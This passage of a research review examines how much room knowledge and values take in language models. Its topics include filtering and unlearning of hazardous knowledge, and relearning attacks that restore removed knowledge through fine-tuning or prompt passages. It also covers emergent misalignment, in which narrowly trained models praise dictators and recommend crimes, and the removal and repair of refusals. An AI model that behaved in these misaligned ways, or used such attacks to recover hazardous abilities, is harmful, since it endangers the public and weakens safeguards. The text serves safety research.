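Filtered models could still use facts in the prompt, and they answered well when it included a research abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, prevented this. But no defence held when the researchers trained the models further on hazardous text and also supplied a passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for such a passage can also read it, so the model may add little.

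Harmless documents can contain a few hazardous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the largest filtered model's compute to predict medical text equally well, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training, the models trained with placeholders refused twice as often as unfiltered models.

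The effect grew with model size, but a larger model may also learn more from text that the filter misses. If a filter misses 1 percent of the documents that state a fact, the fact becomes a hundred times rarer. The threshold exponent that Gu and colleagues measured implies that if a model could only just learn the fact from unfiltered text, a model about 54 times larger could learn it from the remaining documents. Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might learn dangerous abilities from a few missed examples, which would reverse the trend they found.

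### How long filtered models resist relearning

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models resisted relearning throughout. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

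This attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be the greater obstacle, since creating the dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000. The models were also trained on each paper only twice, and a model usually needs many more exposures to learn a fact, so some of the resistance may come from too little repetition.

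A filtered model can match an unfiltered model's loss on one kind of text without having regained the missing facts. This probably explains why filtering looks much weaker in another test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. After only 100,000 tokens, it predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. So few tokens can't have taught it the medicine in the fifth of the training text that the filter removed. It more likely learned how PubMed papers are written. The unfiltered model had not learned this style because it had trained only on educational web pages.

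Glarou and Jaggi made it harder for a model to relearn medicine by adding one step of gradient ascent on medical documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training. The model then needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to relearn it, about 20 times as many as without the ascent steps, and lost little general ability. The filter had already removed most medical text, so the added resistance probably comes more from weights that are harder to train on medicine than from missing information.

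### Can a model infer what filtering leaves out?

A model can work out parts of a skill from other text, though it can't infer a stranger's birthday that way. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king is ever in check. They then tested the models on the first check in new games. The models ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for ordinary models. This comparison leaves out illegal moves, to which the models still assigned substantial probability. When a knight gave check, for example, one model assigned only 57 percent of its probability to legal replies.

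In a related experiment, the models read all the replies to check, but the loss counted only a share f of them. Let the odds be the probability of legal replies divided by the probability of moves that leave the king in danger. The results closely followed

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0),

where odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the replies and odds(0) to a model trained on none. All the models compared had the same loss on other positions. Early in training, odds(0) was about 13 percent of odds(1), but later it was only about 1.4 percent. A filtered model therefore falls further behind an unfiltered one as both improve, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's results.

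The same general progress let the models learn the missing skill from less data. When Marosi and Antal restored the replies late in training, the models needed less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model needed to reach the same level, or 3 to 7.5 percent including the training steps used to restart the optimizer. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled rule of equal difficulty, so they had already learned something specific to the true rule.

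Marosi and Antal found the same with a 7-billion-parameter language model whose training data contained only 3 percent of the usual text on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, against 76 percent for a model trained on unfiltered data. After they restored the Rust text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

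Models of this size also learned national capitals with little further training after the tokens that state them had been filtered out. However, these models had still trained on tokens that state which country a city is in, so they had other evidence about the answers. If a filter removed every trace of an arbitrary fact, a model would have nothing to infer it from. Filtering should therefore delay learning an arbitrary detail more than it delays learning a hazardous procedure that resembles ordinary science.

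### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first apply an ordinary unlearning method to such a model. They then train a student, starting from random weights, to match the next-token probabilities of the unlearned model, the teacher. The teacher's weights may still contain the unwanted knowledge, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

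Fresh weights matter because two models can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in what their weights hold. In one experiment, researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random weights until both matched the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. When they trained all the models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it quickly, while the new one took about as long as the English-only model.

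In practice, the teacher is an imperfectly unlearned model, but distillation still slowed relearning after each of three unlearning methods, in some cases almost as much as perfect filtering did. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor. In a test that removed multiplication and division, the RMU teacher was 62 percent accurate on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 percent for the best method's teacher, and the RMU student relearned the removed skills more easily.

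Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how far the copy departs from the teacher. A higher α made the student more resistant but also took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computing. The method also requires labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

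A test on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was less convincing. The researchers used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. This destroys no information, because dividing by 0.75 would restore the weights. Any removal had to come from the training that followed, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. The model became more resistant to relearning hazardous facts, but its average MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent.

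Even a student with random starting weights can learn suppressed content if it affects the teacher's outputs. For a fact Y that the training text itself does not reveal,

I(student, Y) ≤ I(teacher's outputs, Y),

and the right-hand side need not be zero. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, trained small networks to memorize random labels, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for some of the examples. With three possible labels, the students were right about half the time on examples they had never seen, where guessing would give a third. In some settings they recovered every missing label, because the probabilities described the teacher well enough for the student to reproduce it entirely. These teachers had not undergone unlearning, so the experiment shows a possible way for distillation to fail, not how often it does.

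### Storing knowledge in removable parts

Developers can also control which weights learn from which text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 feed-forward units in each of eight layers. After they deleted these units and retrained the model on virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology but only 0.032 higher on general text.

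Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. Articles labelled as biology updated only these weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

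This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to store a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaked into other weights by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny.

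On Wikipedia, the method needed 5 to 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues expect that models trained this way could still use hazardous facts given in the prompt. A single training run gives two models, so developers could offer the full version to trusted users and the reduced version to everyone else.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual passages. Each time a passage recurs in training, it activates the same small set of reserved neurons, which store the word-for-word memory. The method isolated memorized passages in small models of several sizes, but it requires a consistent identifier for each passage and worked less well when half of the identifiers were wrong.

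### Moving facts to a separate memory

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes language models that look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them in their weights. A small model marks the facts in the training text, the researchers collect them in the database, and the language model learns to query it. Developers can then delete a fact from the database, although the language model may still have learned it from text where the small model failed to mark it.

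*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) instead adds a bank of extra weights, arranged in levels, to a main model. For each text, the model fetches one block of weights from each level. Each level has 16 times as many blocks as the one above it. With four levels, the bank has 16 + 256 + 4,096 + 65,536 = 69,904 blocks, but the model uses only four at a time. Deep blocks receive few updates, and those come from similar texts, so other content interferes less with the rare facts stored there. Performance rose with every increase in bank size.

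DeepSeek's Engram design puts a large lookup table inside the model. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model reads the vectors stored in those rows. A gate then reduces the vectors' influence if they disagree with the context. The gate opens mainly for names and fixed phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that loss on new text fell steadily as the table grew from 258,000 to 10 million slots, with no extra computation.

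*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a full-scale model with 196 billion parameters in such tables. At 8 bits each, they take up about 1.6 trillion bits. The system keeps them in ordinary computer memory and fetches them when needed. Engram wasn't designed for removing facts. Each table has about 16 million rows, far fewer than the number of possible two- to four-token sequences, so unrelated phrases share rows. Deleting the rows for one name could therefore damage what is stored for other phrases.

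### Does moving facts out free room for skills?

A model that no longer has to store facts should have more room for everything else. The web-text scaling law that Gu and colleagues use gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose that facts take up half of a model's capacity. Moving them all out would double the room for other content, and with α = 0.283 the avoidable part of the loss on that content would fall by

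1 − 2^(−0.283) ≈ 18 percent.

If facts take up less room than this, the gain would be smaller.

The reported improvements do not establish that this happens. The limited memory models predicted text better and made fewer factual errors than ordinary models, but their scores for language understanding held steady. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version with 360 million parameters had lower perplexity than models trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of short facts, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that can look up names and dates should do better on both measures even if its skills are unchanged. Engram's falling loss is ambiguous too, because better recall of common phrases would also lower it.

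In another indirect test, Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering out medical text lowered the loss on general text by 0.02 to 0.03. But the filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered ones, so they also saw more general text, which could explain the whole gain. A clearer test would move facts out while keeping the amount of other text fixed, then measure reasoning on problems that require no stored facts.

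### Which deployed models still hold the bits?

Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment allows the most direct comparison, because the relearning text and the test text came from the same source. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The table shows how many tokens of relearning text the altered models needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model did.

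| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Deleting reserved weights | 92 million |

With filtering or deletion, models needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, so most of the information was probably absent. The deletion result may be slightly too favourable, because that model was also a little worse at general text. The model unlearned with RMU needed only about a tenth of the original amount, which suggests it still held much of what it had learned.

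Marosi and Antal's results with chess models support the same conclusion. Models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had lost it needed to relearn it. When training resumed without any such replies, models that had lost the skill through gradient ascent recovered most of it within 12 steps, while models that had never learned it barely changed.

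A distilled student that starts from random weights also comes close to a filtered model by this standard, if the teacher's outputs reveal little. A student that starts from a damaged copy may keep more. When facts are stored in a database or a detachable memory bank, the main weights may hold few of them, but the deployed system still has them while the memory is attached.

This standard suits facts better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful responses, even after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a few documents supply it, while a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without any particular document.

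## How much room do a model's values take?

A model's broad values probably take up little room beyond what the model already needs to understand people and language. Researchers have taught trained models new skills by adding a few hundred to a few million bits, and have changed a model's apparent character with one very small adapter. But these studies did not measure values in bits, and a small change can draw on much that the model had already stored. Long lists of exceptions and local customs probably behave more like rare facts.

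### From scratch or on top of a model

Task complexity, the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Write C(T, δ) for this length when the program must reach a score of δ on task T from nothing, and C(T, δ | θ) when it can use a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

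I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

The measure makes the superficial alignment hypothesis precise. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which of them to show. In terms of the measure, this means that many tasks have a high C(T, δ) but a low C(T, δ | θ) when θ is a pretrained model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three types: those containing a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or the weights of an adapter. A program's length included this content but not standard software libraries. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

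Without help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the school-level word problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent, and one of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4 percent. The models needed longer programs to follow detailed instructions, and scored best with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits.

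Post-training reduced these lengths sharply. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the word problems and 25 million on following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought little further gain. Part of the drop may have occurred because the post-training data included training examples for both tests.

At 2 bits per parameter, even the longest of these programs, at 25 million bits, would take up about 0.2 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's capacity. The program lengths are upper limits. The cost from scratch, C(T, δ), is much harder to estimate, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not calculate how much information the models contain about any of the tasks.

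The measurements covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, not values. The length of a written description gives a rough idea of how much room values take. At the rate Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, a 100,000-character description of good conduct would take about 71,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. This figure is an upper limit only for conduct that a model can reliably produce from a description, and models often fail to do what a prompt describes.

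### Learning with 13 parameters

Some changes to a model's weights are smaller still. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and adjusted only 13 numbers. An ordinary LoRA adapter can't be that small. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and even at its smallest size, rank 1, it has about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion. The new method instead changes a weight matrix W to

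W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from W itself and the matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many layers can share the same ones.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent by training 13 parameters, and to 95 percent by training 120. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold at most 208 bits, about as much as four of the invented biographies described earlier. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this difference to what each method trains the model to learn. Written solutions mix the useful method with incidental wording, and the training loss makes the model learn both. In their account, a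 reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so incidental details tend to cancel out over many attempts.

A model can't learn arithmetic from 208 bits. The model in this study had already been through post-training and could solve most of the problems before the 208 bits were trained. The researchers suggest that it already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and the researchers note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

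Small updates also work outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained ordinary adapters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then trained much smaller adapters to imitate these and rounded each parameter to one of five values, or 2.3 bits. The small adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. But a program can check the answers in all four areas, which is not true of many questions about values.

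### What rewards and demonstrations can store

Reinforcement learning can work with small updates partly because it supplies little information. In each episode, the model attempts a task and receives a score. A score that only marks the attempt right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, however long the attempt. A demonstration, by contrast, gives the model information with every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter has nearly ten times that many parameters, and in the experiments rank-1 adapters learned as well as full training.

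Larger runs still need few parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At 1 bit per episode and 2 bits per parameter, what it learned would fit in about 2.7 million parameters. Developers who train a model's conduct may use a finer score, but a grade on a 100-point scale carries at most 6.6 bits.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, published in July 2026, measured how much adapters can hold and how much of that capacity training uses. On a small frozen model, adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained all the weights. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so it could hold roughly 80 million bits, far more than the reinforcement learning runs above supply.

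The researchers then trained the same kind of adapter on a model with 500 million parameters, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Most of the questions asked for a detail from a record in the prompt. A few asked for random codes that appeared only in the training answers, so the adapter could answer them only if it had stored the codes. Adapters trained with supervision stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 percent of that in eight-digit codes, while those trained with reinforcement learning stored none.

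Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses, of which at most 10 were right. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly. Reinforcement learning does store some information when the model already produces the right answer often. After training on three-digit addition, adapters trained with reinforcement learning were about as accurate as supervised ones, but they held about 57 bits specific to their 2,000 training examples, compared with about 193 for the supervised adapters.

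If values work the same way, reinforcement learning can strengthen a disposition the model already shows occasionally, but a custom the model would never guess will be hard to teach this way. Yes-or-no judgments should be easier, because a model that is unsure will sometimes give the right answer. But the model must still learn which cases an exception covers, and that can take many more bits than the yes-or-no answer itself.

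### Changing a model's character

Most evidence on character itself comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

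A very small adapter is enough to cause this. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter has one parameter for each row and each column of the matrix it changes, or fewer than 20,000 in this model. The July 2026 adapter study measured up to about 2.5 bits per parameter at rank 1. At that rate, the adapter could hold at most 50,000 bits, or about 1,000 invented biographies.

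It is less clear how easily the change reverses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restores good behaviour. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after 40 examples, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths. The speed of recovery is therefore a poor measure of how much the model had stored.

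A small adapter's lack of room might contribute to broad misbehaviour, but it can't be the only cause. "Give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else", so an adapter short of capacity might learn the simpler one. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tested this idea with adapters of different ranks. The results were noisy, but models with high-rank adapters, which have more room, still became misaligned.

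The behaviour also has no single location in the model. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* found that an adapter in one layer could produce it, but adding a fixed direction taken from that adapter to the model's activity reproduced only part of the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on a different kind of harmful advice. They ranked the attention heads by how strongly each one pushed the model's activity toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

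| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Five of the model's 576 heads therefore account for much of the behaviour, though the test used only nine questions.

Refusals of harmful requests also seem to depend on a small part of the weights in one sense. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a safe model on 500 harmful answers until it stopped refusing and recorded how its weights had changed. The researchers reversed this change and kept only the part that lay along the main patterns of the safe model's activity when it refuses. They then added this part to models that had lost their refusals during training for other purposes. A Llama 3.1 model trained to classify news refused 4 percent of one set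 of harmful requests before the repair and all of them afterward, while its accuracy at classifying news fell from 86 to 85 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that refusals occupy a low-rank subspace, meaning a small number of directions in each layer, that is separate from general ability.

A low rank does not necessarily mean few bits. A rank-1 change to every weight matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, so a rank-10 change has about 30 million. Zhou and colleagues also found that the number of directions needed varies by layer. Their result shows that the change has low rank, but not how precisely the model must store each number.

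### Why a small edit does not mean small storage

The length of an edit is an upper limit on C(T, δ | θ), the information needed to specify a behaviour once the model is given. It does not measure I(T, δ; θ), the information about the behaviour that the model already contains. Suppose a model can imitate a thousand kinds of speaker, one of which is a reckless adviser. Choosing that speaker takes about 10 bits. Writing as that speaker about medicine, finance and sport may depend on many millions of bits, but the edit does not have to supply them because they are already in the model.

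*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that emergent misalignment works this way. Before any harmful training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions out of 5,120 for each of four subjects. The sets of directions overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random sets.

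Nadaf then trained the model on harmful advice while removing these directions from its activity at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model's activity made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned without further training. Harmful training therefore seems to use a representation of reckless speakers that the model already has.

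Four numbers per layer can specify a point among these directions, but the directions have meaning only because many weights produce them and respond to them. Editing the weights after training also failed to remove the behaviour. Nadaf attributed only 0.3 percent of the total weight change to the directions, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. After another edit, the same amount of steering as before brought the behaviour back. These failures are less informative than the training experiment because the edits relied on a way of translating the directions into weights that turned out to have little to do with the misalignment.

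The study covers one model. Blocking the directions also stopped that model from learning the harmful advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad adviser. Nadaf also started from a post-trained model, so the directions might not come from pretraining. Two other results suggest that they do, at least in part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activity on particular questions when it had only been pretrained, and used it to predict how aligned the model's answers to those questions would be after harmful training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a similar direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8 percent of the second model's answers became misaligned, compared with 1.1 percent when they added a random direction. The effect is small, and they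 found that whether training uses the direction at all depends on the training method.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that harmful training partly damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If this is right, the small adapters are even weaker evidence about the size of values, because damaging an ability takes little information when many more changes would damage it than would build it.

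The size of the change in a model's weights can overstate how much the model learned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss an earlier method that compressed the difference between a model before and after further training to about 1 bit per parameter. That is about 3 billion bits for a 3-billion-parameter model, but the largest training set in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments contains only about 30 million bits. A model can't learn more information from its training data than the data contain, even if training changes every weight.

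How much room a model's values take depends partly on whether we count the concepts behind them. A model needs certain concepts to understand honesty, but it would need most of them anyway to follow a novel or a court report in which someone lies. Being honest probably takes little room beyond what understanding honesty takes. A developer who removed the disposition to be honest could hope to free only that additional room.

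### Broad dispositions and particular cases

The threshold rule suggests which parts of a model's values should survive when room is short. What follows is an inference, because the rule was derived for facts in pretraining data. Suppose that a disposition takes S bits to store, matters in a share f of the training examples, and saves g bits of loss each time. Each stored bit then saves

f × g / S.

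With made-up but cautious figures of 10,000 bits for S, one half for f and 5 bits for g, the value per bit is 0.00025. An arbitrary fact would have to appear in one of every 4,000 training examples to be worth as much per bit, and very few facts are that common. A broad disposition should therefore be among the last things a model loses when capacity is short.

In pretraining, this argument applies to the concept of honesty but not to the disposition to be honest. Web text contains honest and dishonest speakers, and a model lowers its loss by predicting both. Post-training has to supply the preference for honesty, and almost all of its examples can show honest conduct. Research on elasticity suggests that later training may still weaken a disposition for reasons unrelated to capacity.

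Particular cases take up different amounts of a model's capacity. Some follow from a general value. A model that has learned what kindness is can infer that a joke may be cruel at a funeral, so it doesn't have to store that case separately. Other cases are arbitrary, such as which hand to use when offering a gift or which officials must receive a report of an accident in a given town. A model has to store each of these individually, as it does people's birthdays.

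Two experiments described above show that pretraining greatly reduces the room needed to add a skill but not the room needed to store arbitrary content. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested a version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights. None of their programs brought it above 1.1 percent on word problems, while the best program for the pretrained version reached 67.6 percent. In the adapter study, adapters on a network with random weights stored slightly more random text than adapters on a pretrained one, once the researchers let training adjust the scale of the network's output.

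Arbitrary content also needs repetition. Each eight-digit code in that study contained 26.4 bits. Over three passes through the data, the adapters stored 4.5 of these bits when a code appeared once in the training set, 18.9 when it appeared 4 times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. A local norm that appears in only a few documents should be similarly hard to learn, and even harder in pretraining, where far more text competes with it.

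A list of such exceptions is unlikely to be too large for a model to store. If one in every hundred cases is an exception to a rule, and nothing predicts which, recording the exceptions takes about 8 bits each. Ten thousand exceptions would take 80,000 bits, which would fit in 40,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. As with rare drug warnings, each exception probably appears too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it. Developers could add more examples of the exceptions they know about.

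Smaller models should have more trouble with both kinds of content. Their threshold frequency is higher, so they should miss more of the rare cases. They also seem to need larger changes to learn a new behaviour. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on six sets of mathematics problems. Training just 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 66 percent of the improvement it got from full training. Training 16 parameters gave the 3-billion-parameter model about 29 percent. If character follows the same pattern, a small model will need more training to acquire a broad disposition and will then apply it with fewer of the exceptions.

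Researchers could test this with the method they used for biographies. They could invent a society with a few general principles and thousands of arbitrary customs, vary how often each custom appears in the training text, and train models of several sizes. Even small models should learn the principles, but models should fail to learn customs that appear less often than some threshold, which should be lower for larger models. A small model would then tend to apply the general principle where a custom calls for something else, and a test with only ordinary cases would not detect the error.

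## Do values and knowledge compete for the same room?

Values and knowledge share a model's parameters, but there is little evidence that they compete for capacity in the models studied so far. Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks, and later training often undoes the safety training. Researchers have reduced both problems without enlarging the model, by changing the updates or the training data. That should not work if the problems came from a lack of capacity. Values and knowledge might still compete in a small model that is already full, but nobody seems to have tested this.

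### Four explanations

If a model is short of capacity, it either loses some knowledge when it stores new values or loses those values when later training uses the same capacity. This conflict should appear only when the model is full, fade as models grow, and persist even with careful training.

Interference can cause the same damage in a model with spare capacity. An update that teaches a model to refuse requests also changes weights that other abilities use. Developers should be able to reduce this damage by steering the updates, without adding parameters.

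Values may also be fragile because alignment examples are a tiny share of everything a model trains on, so the best fit to all the data mostly reflects the other data. If so, raising the share of alignment examples should help at any model size.

Finally, the model may generalize too narrowly from its training examples, learning a habit tied to certain wordings or situations instead of the value the developers intended. In that case, more varied examples should help more than additional examples of the same kind.

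These explanations can all be partly true, and their predictions overlap. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found that ordinary text interfered with a rare task far less in large models than in small ones, so a conflict that shrinks as models get larger could come from interference as easily as from a shortage of capacity.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case that values and knowledge compete, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if further training on a small dataset returns it to its pretraining behaviour, and explain elasticity through data compression.

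The theory treats each text as a string of zeros and ones. All the texts in a dataset form a tree that branches at each symbol, and each branch has a weight equal to the share of texts that follow it. A model learns the weights exactly down to some depth and learns nothing below it. Larger models reach a greater depth. Training on several datasets merges their trees by averaging the weights, with each dataset counted in proportion to its size.

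Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that disturbs the model. Let s₁ and s₂ be the rates at which the compression of D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows. The main theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

s₂ ≈ k × s₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance changes the model's compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

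The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The branch weights in every dataset must follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, and the datasets must be statistically independent. The model must also fit all three datasets at once, whereas developers train on them in sequence and may never return to the pretraining data.

There is also a problem with the theorem's direction. Ji and colleagues conclude that both datasets become harder to compress. But before the disturbance, the model in their theory is the best possible code for D₁ and D₂ together. A very small change to the best code leaves the total length the same to a first approximation, so

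|D₁| × s₁ + |D₂| × s₂ = 0.

One dataset can therefore lose only if the other gains. The two rates do differ in size by a factor of k, but they have opposite signs. When the datasets are independent, the alignment data gain slightly, because the disturbance dilutes pretraining patterns that fit the alignment data badly. A disturbance that contradicted the alignment data would harm them, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

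Even if the direction were right, the theorem would describe the effect of a dataset's share of the training data, not a shortage of capacity. Model size affects only the depth of the tree and does not appear in k. The alignment data is at a disadvantage because there is little of it.

### The experiments on elasticity

The experiments support elasticity better than the theorem does. In one set, Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models on a dataset and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The researchers infer that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the two kinds of training used different texts, and the earlier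 versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

In another set of experiments, Ji and colleagues tested what they call rebound. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started out more positive, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers, with a different training method, and when the negative examples came first.

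Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that rebound was worse in the larger ones, where the initial fall was faster. A model with 72 billion parameters also showed rebound. These results count against the idea that models lose their alignment for lack of capacity, because that should make rebound worst in small models. They are not clear evidence that larger models retain what they learned in pretraining more strongly, since larger models may just learn more from each example, including examples of the opposite behaviour.

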